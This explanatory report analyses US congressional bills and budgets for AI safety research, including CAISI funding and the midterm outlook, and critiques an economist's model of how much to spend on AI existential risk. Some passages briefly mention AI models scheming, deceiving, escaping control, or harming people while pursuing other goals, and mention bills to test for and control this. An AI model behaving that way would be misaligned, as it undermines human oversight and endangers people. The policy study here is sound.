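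The roadmap's funding for safety research would have depended almost entirely on how Congress divided the money. If robustness and safety had received 6% of the full $32 billion, the same share as in NSF's computing grants, they would have gotten about $1.9 billion a year, or eight times the high estimate of what the United States and Britain spend now. This assumption is very generous, since 6% of the money for election grants or export-control software is unlikely to be spent on safety research. If chips and other projects had taken all but $5 billion, 6% of the remainder would have been $300 million.

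### The senators and their critics

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions to the Senate roadmap in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the roadmap offered $32 billion for research and development but "few meaningful proposals to address AI safety and harmful impacts". The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the senators had barely acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, for example when landlords use them to screen tenants.

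Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, warned that the funding could strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. A university that receives a grant to train models may well spend much of it on computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It could spend a safety research grant the same way, so the objection would also apply to a program that funded only safety research.

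Most of these critics, however, wanted Congress to pass laws, not to move money from AI innovation to safety research. AI Now wanted to require companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a participant in one of the forums, argued that Congress needed to pass "guardrails" as well as invest in innovation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and another participant, did criticise the choice of research, but he thought the senators were giving too much to narrow technical work and too little to the study of AI's effects on society. He might well have said the same of a large alignment program.

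Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticized the roadmap from the other direction. He liked much of it but thought parts of it responded to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". His examples were new export controls and the possibility of treating powerful AI systems like nuclear secrets, neither of which is a research program.

The senators defended the spending mainly by citing its benefits. Rounds said that AI might help cure some cancers and that better weapons systems might help the country avoid a war, according to SecurityWeek. Heinrich stressed the American lead over other countries. Schumer had called innovation his "North Star" shortly before the release, though he added that AI would not reach its potential if it damaged civil rights or economic security. He presented the roadmap as a starting point for the Senate's committees, which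 would settle the details. This answers some of the complaints about vagueness, but it also left any safety budget for the committees to decide.

### What happened to the money

The proposed emergency increase in funding did not happen. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that federal non-defense AI research and development was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That is roughly a fifth of the $16 billion the commission proposed for that year and a tenth of the senators' $32 billion.

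Spending was closer to the path at first, reaching about $3 billion in fiscal 2023 against the path's $4 billion. But Ambrose reported that only $1.8 billion of this was for projects with a "core" focus on AI. If the commission's starting figure of $1 billion counted only core projects, spending had less than doubled in three years. Legal caps on federal spending then made further increases difficult in fiscal 2024 and 2025, which was one reason the senators had turned to emergency money. According to the Atlantic Council, spending plateaued at around $3.3 billion a year. CSIS still wants the government to spend more, but concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking.

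The $32 billion plan included chip research, election grants and building repairs, so neither it nor the missing $29 billion a year was a budget for AI safety research. Comparing the $32 billion with the $10 million that Congress has allowed for the AI Safety Institute would suggest that senators once wanted a safety program 3,200 times as large, which none of them proposed. The $100 billion is even less suitable for this comparison because it was a five-year total for ten technologies.

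The mistake also misrepresents what Congress declined to fund. Congress's failure to provide $32 billion shows that it was unwilling to pay for a very large increase in AI research, at least through emergency spending. It shows much less about how Congress would have treated a $200 million request for safety research alone, because the senators never specified an amount for that part of their plan.

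## Which bills of 2025 and 2026 would fund AI safety research?

Among the main AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2025 and 2026, only one that has cleared a committee would authorize a set annual sum for a body that mostly does AI safety work, with $20 million a year for CAISI. Other bills would create prizes, testing facilities or shared computing power that safety researchers could use, but most of them leave the amounts to later spending laws. The tougher safety bills that followed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 would mostly regulate companies.

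### A plan for safety grants

H.R. 6402 comes closest to creating a grant program for AI safety research, though it would only produce a plan for one. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, introduced it on December 3, 2025. According to congress.wiki's summary, which covers two sections of the bill, the head of the National Academy of Sciences would first publish guiding principles for AI research after consulting industry, universities and the public. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Academy, which advises the government, would also send Congress a detailed proposal for grants to support safety research and the development of safe models. The proposal would include a timeline, a process for choosing recipients, a budget for running the program and a request for an appropriation, but the bill names no sum.

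Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Kiley introduced it, the proposal might not have arrived until December 2026, and Congress would still have had to decide whether to fund it. But the Academy might estimate what the research would cost, which the $32 billion plan did not do. congress.wiki warns that companies could shape the principles to suit themselves and that the grants might duplicate existing federal programs. It lists no progress on the bill since Kiley introduced it.

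### Testing facilities and prizes

In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, and Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, both Democrats, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). The bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and make it responsible for helping companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems.

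Some of CAISI's 17 functions under the bill are clearly safety work, such as supporting red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. Others, such as listing occupations workers should train for and looking for ways to use AI against fraud, are not. The senators set no budget, so CAISI's director would decide how to divide any money Congress later provided.

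The bill would also have NIST and the Energy Department run a program of "testbeds", or facilities for testing AI systems. Staff would prioritize security problems, including whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. They would also look for ways to test with less computing power, which could make testing cheaper for outside researchers. Developers would take part voluntarily. The Energy Department's laboratories would normally charge for their computers and expertise, so without new money, the program could use up a large part of CAISI's budget.

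The most promising part of the U.S. Senate bill for outside researchers is a set of prizes. It lists 14 possible topics, and three of them are mainly about safety:

- making AI systems explainable, including by studying their internal workings
- understanding AI well enough to interpret, control and steer it
- preventing malicious use

The other topics include ship propulsion, wireless communications and detecting fentanyl at the border. Officials could choose any of them, or none, because the bill says only that they "may" set up the prizes. The agencies' prize competitions would also depend on later appropriations.

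Each competition would also have to benefit American industry and economic competitiveness, which is easier to show for a better chip than for a method of detecting hidden aims in a model. Individual winners would have to be American citizens or permanent residents, so a foreign doctoral student at an American university could do the winning work and be unable to collect the prize. Under the bill, government auditors would study whether prizes produce anything that researchers wouldn't have developed anyway, and whether ordinary grants would work as well.

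The bill is with the Senate Commerce Committee. The same four senators introduced an earlier version in 2024. The committee approved it, but supporters failed to attach it to that year's defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* attributes that failure to opposition from a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee.

The AI Grand Challenges Act, S. 3809, would fund prizes through NSF. Its Senate sponsors are Democrats Cory Booker and Martin Heinrich and Republican Mike Rounds. Each prize would be worth at least $1 million, according to *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, from Booker's office. BillTrack50's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists safety among the possible topics, alongside health, energy and national security, but NSF could run the program without offering a safety prize. The American Institute of Physics's *AI Grand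 Challenges Act of 2026* lists no action after the bill's introduction in February.

### From $100 million to $20 million for CAISI

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027 through 2029, or $300 million in total. Obernolte's bill now contains a fifth as much for CAISI.

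The draft covered so much that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so it was split into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The one on CAISI is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on June 18 with the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three other Republicans. It would authorize only $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total.

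Almost everyone who spoke about the $20 million thought it was too small. At the House Science Committee's meeting on June 25, Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. But he also wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill", perhaps because he feared that a larger sum would lose it votes in the full House. The committee reported that its members approved the bill 29–0 with the $20 million unchanged.

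In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack. He said the center needed money to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Obernolte still expected the real need to be "closer to $100 million a year", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported.

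Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would pay for about 190 more positions, at the cost per position in NIST's fiscal 2027 request. The center might not be able to hire that many specialists quickly, and the bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" it could recruit. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

Some of the $20 million would also go to work other than safety research. The bill's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation, and it would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Saxena reported that none of the bills approved by the committee had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill that could get a vote in December.

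### Computing power for researchers

The National AI Research Resource could make independent safety research cheaper. In April 2026, U.S. Senators Young, Rounds, Heinrich and Booker introduced S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), which would turn the resource's pilot into a permanent program run by NSF. Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could apply for computing time, data, software and models, as could small companies with federal funding.

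Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, lead a companion bill in the House, H.R. 2385, which the House Science Committee has approved.

*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, describes the bill as also focusing on safety and reliability, but the word "safety" doesn't appear in the bill's text. The bill would give the resource the general aims of advancing AI research and training workers. A team studying how to detect deception in models could apply for computing time, as could a team trying to make a small model write better advertisements, but the bill reserves no time for either.

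S. 4441 does not authorize any sum. NSF could charge some users and spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, but it would also have to offer a free tier. The Lobby News doubts that fees could pay for the full resource. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the resource would cost about $2.6 billion over six years, or $430 million a year. If safety researchers used 6% of it, the share that robustness and safety projects had in NSF's computing grants, they would receive about $26 million worth of resources a year. That would be more than H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI, but it would depend on Congress funding the resource at 14 times the $30 million that President Biden requested for the pilot in fiscal 2025.

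### Bills that regulate AI companies

The safety bills that got the most attention in 2026 would restrict what companies may build or release. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey published in November by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes many of them. Its summaries of bills on advanced models mention no research funding.

The strictest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would give safety researchers more time but wouldn't fund their work. The agency might eventually hire its own researchers or give grants if it had a budget.

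The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks, report accidents and submit to outside audits. A new Commerce Department official would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make large developers keep a way to shut down their systems. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, puts the maximum fine at $20 million a day, as much as Obernolte's bill would authorize for CAISI in a year. Both bills would regulate companies rather than create research programs, though they would probably lead companies to spend more on safety.

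Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, in July. It would create a framework for testing advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting accidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Developing good tests would require research, but they give no figure for its funding. Warner also proposed a national fund that month, but it would pay for retraining workers and other help with changes in the job market.

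Other bills would give government agencies work close to research. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an Energy Department program to test advanced systems, including for scheming and loss of control, and require developers to take part. Blumenthal described this as "vital research", and government scientists could learn a lot from access to a model's code and training data. But FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* mentions no budget for the program.

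The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents, apparently with no extra money for the research.

In November Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that each review could last 30 days and be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the safeguard would depend on the agency having enough skilled staff. The article mentions no new funding for them.

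Another Senate bill may follow. In mid-September, WLRN reported that the Republicans John Thune and Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had announced a revived AI safety bill but had not formally introduced it, so they had not yet committed to a sum in a formal bill.

### Table of bills and sums

The sums below are ceilings or proposals, not appropriations. "None reported" means published descriptions of the bill mention no research money.

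| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Sum for research | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6402 | Kiley (R) | Plan safety research grants | None | Introduced December 2025 |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Establish CAISI in law, testbeds and optional prizes | None | In Senate committee |
| S. 3809, AI Grand Challenges Act | Booker (D), Rounds (R) | Offer AI prizes, possibly for safety | At least $1 million a prize | Introduced February 2026 |
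| S. 4441, CREATE AI Act | Young (R), Heinrich (D) | Provide computing power for all kinds of AI research | None | In Senate committee; House companion approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Establish CAISI in law, among much else | $100 million a year for CAISI, fiscal 2027–2029 | Draft, later split into 11 bills |
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Establish CAISI in law | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved in House committee, 29–0 |
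| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require government tests | None reported | Introduced September 2025 |
| S. 5061, Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | Set up testing and accident reporting | None reported | Introduced July 2026 |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Regulate developers | None reported | Trahan rewriting it, November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Regulate developers | None reported | Introduced July 2026 |
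| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence | None reported | Introduced September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Have NIST develop controls for AI agents | None reported | Announced September 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Require government reviews | None reported | In House committees |

If Congress enacted every bill in the table that authorizes a stated annual sum, the bills would authorize up to $20 million a year for CAISI. The $100 million in the draft comes from an earlier version of the same proposal, so the two amounts should not be added. CAISI already gets about $10 million, so the new money would be at most about $10 million a year.

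### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate 56–44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not become law by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

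The change should help the proposals for CAISI. Babin will lose the chairmanship of the House Science Committee, and Lofgren, who was ready to vote for $100 million, is the obvious successor if she remains its senior Democrat. Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell, its senior Democrat and a sponsor of S. 3952, is in line to replace him and could then decide when the committee votes on the bill. Obernolte will be in the minority, but most of his bills have Democratic cosponsors who could reintroduce them.

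Democrats will also chair the appropriations committees, which have more influence over funding. The House and Senate may still resist creating a new body for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader in December, had not said whether he wanted a joint committee. Such bodies could hold hearings on AI safety and recommend a budget, but they would probably not control spending.

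President Trump can still veto bills, and Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. They would also need four Republican senators to get most bills past a filibuster. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and he is very unlikely to sign the Sanders and Casar bill. He is much more likely to approve more money for CAISI because his own administration has asked for it. Divided government could therefore favor modest research funding over strict regulation, even though many of the Democrats who won seats campaigned on regulation.

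Bipartisan support may weaken. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to make it tougher on developers and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by the end of November. If a new version of the CAISI bill were added to that act, Republicans who like the center might vote against the package because of its regulations. But more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with Beyer and Moran among its leaders. The members plan to help write AI bills, and a separate CAISI bill would be an obvious one for them to support.

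### How authorized sums compare with appropriations

Congress has never authorized CAISI, so there is no record of how appropriators treat a funding ceiling set for the center itself. They gave it about $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. That is half of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill and a tenth of the $100 million he wanted. Passing the bill would not raise CAISI's budget unless appropriators also gave the center more than they have so far.

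The nearest precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act, which appropriators never funded in full. But that law was much bigger, and appropriators are less likely to reject an extra $10 million for CAISI as too expensive. They could still reject it because they have other priorities for NIST.

An authorization may still help, because it would give supporters an agreed figure to cite when appropriators divide up the money and make CAISI harder for a future administration to abolish. But a low figure could also work against them. The administration requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, while H.R. 9363 would authorize only $20 million. Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount, and they have funded CAISI for three years without any authorization, but a member who wanted to refuse the full request could point out that even the center's supporters had voted for less.

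Congress was late with at least part of its fiscal 2027 budget. The fiscal year began in October 2026, but Senate appropriators did not release their proposal for the Department of Homeland Security until November 12, MeriTalk reported. The proposal recommended about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend computer networks and infrastructure. That is about 134 times what Obernolte's bill would authorize for CAISI in the same year.

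## How does an economist arrive at 1% of GDP or more?

The estimate of 1% of GDP comes from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he multiplied the value that US agencies place on saving a life by the chance that AI kills everyone, then adjusted for how much spending would lower that chance. In most of the cases he tried, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if he gave no weight to future generations. But Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and his model appears to count only about a tenth of what a ten-year program would cost.

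Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic. The newsletter Platypus Economics disclosed the move and noted that he had written his papers on AI risk beforehand.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Airbags show how economists compare money with lives. According to Platypus Economics, airbags add several hundred dollars to the price of a car, or about $6 billion a year across the United States, and save about 5,000 people a year. That is $1.2 million per life saved.

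Regulators judge whether this is a good price using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life among them. US agencies use a value of about $10 million, so the 5,000 lives saved each year are worth $50 billion, far more than the airbags cost.

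The $10 million describes what people pay to avoid small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Hardly anyone would agree to die for it. A 1% chance of dying is 1,000 times larger than the risk in the example, and many people couldn't pay 1,000 times as much to avoid it.

### From $10 million to 5% of GDP

Jones begins with a calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

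They wouldn't have to pay it all at once. If the danger comes some time in the next 20 years, they could pay $5,000 a year, which is just under 6% of GDP per person. Jones rounds this to 5%. If the danger is only ten years away, the annual payment doubles.

He treats the 1% risk as a reasonable benchmark, well below what many AI researchers estimate. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives reasons to distrust such answers. People are bad at judging small probabilities, the wording of a question affects the reply, and critics have accused the survey's organizers of asking from the perspective of people already worried. Nobody can check a 1% risk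 of extinction against past cases, as regulators can with the risk of car crashes.

The short calculation also assumes that the money removes the entire risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business executives, Jones (2025) called the calculation "incomplete" because it leaves out how effective the spending is. He still thought $100 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP, was easy to justify.

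### The Covid comparison

Jones also starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and killed 1.3 million Americans. In response, people stayed home and businesses closed, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones reasons that if Americans gave up that much to limit a 0.3% risk, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile for AI, which many experts consider at least as dangerous.

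The 4% was lost output, such as meals that restaurants didn't serve and wages that waiters didn't earn, rather than spending on research. It shows that people will accept large losses to avoid dying, but not that a government could usefully spend the same amount on scientists and computers.

Jones admits that 4% may not have been the right amount for Covid. In earlier work, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. That is seven times as much, so the comparison is a loose guide at best.

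In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier points out another difference between the pandemic and AI risk. People who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

### The model

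To allow for effectiveness, Jones built a simple model. One representative person stands for the whole population and divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and mitigation spending, x. Mitigation spending means any resources given up to reduce AI risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period lasting T years. The person chooses x to maximize:

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV, where c + x = y

The symbols have these meanings:

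- u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from consumption
- δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises
- V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if the danger passes
- β reduces the weight of later utility, by 1% a year

Spending more on mitigation means consuming less now, but it improves the chance of living to enjoy V. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth the same either way:

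u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar spent on mitigation lowers the probability of extinction.

Jones then has to choose a formula linking spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people who each spend x, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the removable risk that is left, so later dollars remove less than earlier ones.

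Because α is hard to picture, Jones replaces it with ξ, the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. The two are linked by αN = −T ln(1 − ξ), where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, the condition for the best level of spending becomes:

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV / u′(c)

The left side rises with spending and the right side falls, so they can be equal at only one level of spending. If the right side is below 1 when spending is zero, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

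| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 (about $10 million) | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
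| θ | Risk aversion | 2 | Fixed |

Risk aversion, θ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person consumes more. When θ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter of what it was.

### A worked example

Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.5%, and everything else is at its baseline value. Jones offers a shortcut for finding s, the share of GDP to spend each year:

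s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

WTP is the willingness to pay to get rid of all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A 40-year-old with 40 years left has a remaining life worth $10 million. When the danger comes in ten years, 30 of those years will be left, worth $7.5 million.
2. After discounting for the ten-year wait, that equals about 120 times annual consumption, which is $56,000 a person.
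3. Spending can remove half of the 0.5% risk, or 0.25%. Multiplying 0.25% by 120 gives a willingness to pay of 0.3, or 30% of a year's GDP.
4. The effectiveness term is 1/(0.5 × 10), which is 0.2, or 20%.
5. Subtracting 20% from 30% leaves 10% of GDP.

The shortcut is slightly off because it doesn't account for how each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Jones's exact answer is 8.3%, the value at which both sides of the full condition equal about 1.8.

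### Jones's results

With the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
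| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective research can reduce the optimal amount of spending. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending falls to 12.5% of GDP, because people can get most of the benefit for less.

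The last row adds some concern for people not yet born. Jones counts one future generation of the same size as today's population, and values a newborn's life twice as highly as a 40-year-old's remaining life. This nearly doubles the optimal level of spending, but the baseline is already very large. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

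Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from the ranges in the earlier table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. (The paper's conclusion gives "more than 8%" as the result for the baseline assumptions, but those produce 15.8%.) When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was zero in only 13% of the runs.

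The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is low or the money does little good. In the shortcut, this happens when ξT × WTP is less than 1. The baseline value is 3, so making spending five times less effective would lower it to 0.6, below the threshold. A risk of 0.1% would also bring the best amount to zero.

Fewer than 2% of the runs fell between zero and 1% of GDP. This gap comes from the formula Jones chose for risk, in which the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the ten-billionth, so either billions of dollars are worth spending or none are. "At least 1%" therefore sounds more robust than it is.

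Jones became a little more cautious as he revised the paper. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios. By March, he wrote that it "can be justified".

### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

These percentages look far too high, because the model seems to mix up years and decades. In the baseline, each American gives up 15.8% of income every year for ten years. On an income of $85,000 a year, that comes to about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. People would therefore pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

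In the model, the benefits of spending build up over all ten years, but the cost is counted as if people paid for only one. The 30% in the worked example is a share of a single year's GDP, so spread over ten years it is 3% a year. Subtracting 20% from that gives a negative number, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. The baseline gives the same answer, since its 60% willingness to pay becomes 6% a year. The short calculation doesn't have this problem, because Jones divides the $100,000 by 20 years.

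Summarizing the baseline in conference slides from August 2025, Jones wrote that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost $85,000 a person for a reduction in risk worth $25,000.

Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raised this in their comments on the paper, and Jones may be interpreting the model in a way he doesn't explain. But the check in dollars needs only his own figures for income, risk and the value of a life.

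Correcting the baseline model has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 5% risk, the lower of the two survey medians, would then justify the 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk. A 1% risk would justify no spending, and by a rough calculation, most of the simulation runs would come out at zero instead of a third. But if spending a year's GDP eliminated 90% of the removable risk instead of half, a 1% risk would justify spending about 1.4% of GDP a year.

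Spending 1% of GDP is therefore defensible for someone who thinks the risk is at least a few percent, or who expects mitigation to work much better than Jones assumed. A 1% risk, combined with his other baseline assumptions, doesn't justify spending that much.

### What the money would achieve

Willingness to pay is an upper limit on what to spend. The lives that airbags save are worth $50 billion a year, but drivers pay only $6 billion because that is what airbags cost. The $44 billion difference is not a reason to buy more airbags. Similarly, $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove a 1% risk of extinction. It is not an estimate of what removing the risk would cost, or evidence that anyone knows how to do it.

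Jones's values for effectiveness don't come from any study of AI safety research. He simply tries a wide range. In another quick calculation, he multiplies three numbers:

- 0.01 for effectiveness, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level
- a 1% risk of extinction
- a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption

The product is 1.8%, which he takes as a rough minimum for the share of GDP to spend. He calls the 0.01 "plausible", but Lashkari put two question marks beside it.

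This calculation gives $1,000 a person. If that is the total for a ten-year program, it is $100 a person each year, or about $34 billion a year for the whole country. That is only about 0.1% of GDP, but more than 100 times the high estimate of what the United States and Britain spend now. If the effectiveness were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the result would be $3.4 billion a year. An error in this guess would change the budget by the same factor. That is one reason to ask how large a benefit would justify a given cost, as RAND does in its $10 billion analysis.

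Research also may not follow the smooth curve in Jones's formula. The first few billion dollars could pay for obvious experiments that nobody has had the money to run, and do far more good than the next hundred billion. Or the money could achieve very little until someone has a new idea. So a result of zero from the model means only that a dollar isn't worth spending if it works no better than Jones assumed, not that CAISI's $10 million is wasted.

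Even if 1% of GDP were right, much of it might not go to research. Jones asks in his slides whether effective mitigation might mean slowing AI down, or focusing on narrow systems for uses such as medicine. If a company delays a model by six months to make it safer, the revenue it loses counts as mitigation, just as lost output did during Covid. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, which makes it hard to separate safety spending from the choice of how much AI to build.

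The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, a large research budget would do little to reduce the risk. But he offers the claim about slowing AI as a premise and doesn't examine any safety research. He also argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to kill people who find it too useful to threaten. That argument doesn't cover an AI system that harms people while pursuing some other goal.

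Jones never says who should pay, so the spending does not have to be public. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research. He also pointed to the race between AI companies, which a government could address with rules instead of research money.

### Asteroids and other countries

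Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. Her main doubt is whether governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones's method implies, so she looked at what they spend on another extinction risk.

The United States has spent less than $2 billion since 2015 on defending the planet from asteroids, including a successful 2022 test that changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier generously puts the total cost at $3 billion. She guesses that the work halved the risk of an asteroid killing the US population, which lowers the probability by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves an average of about 4,100 lives, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with the $7.5 million Jones uses.

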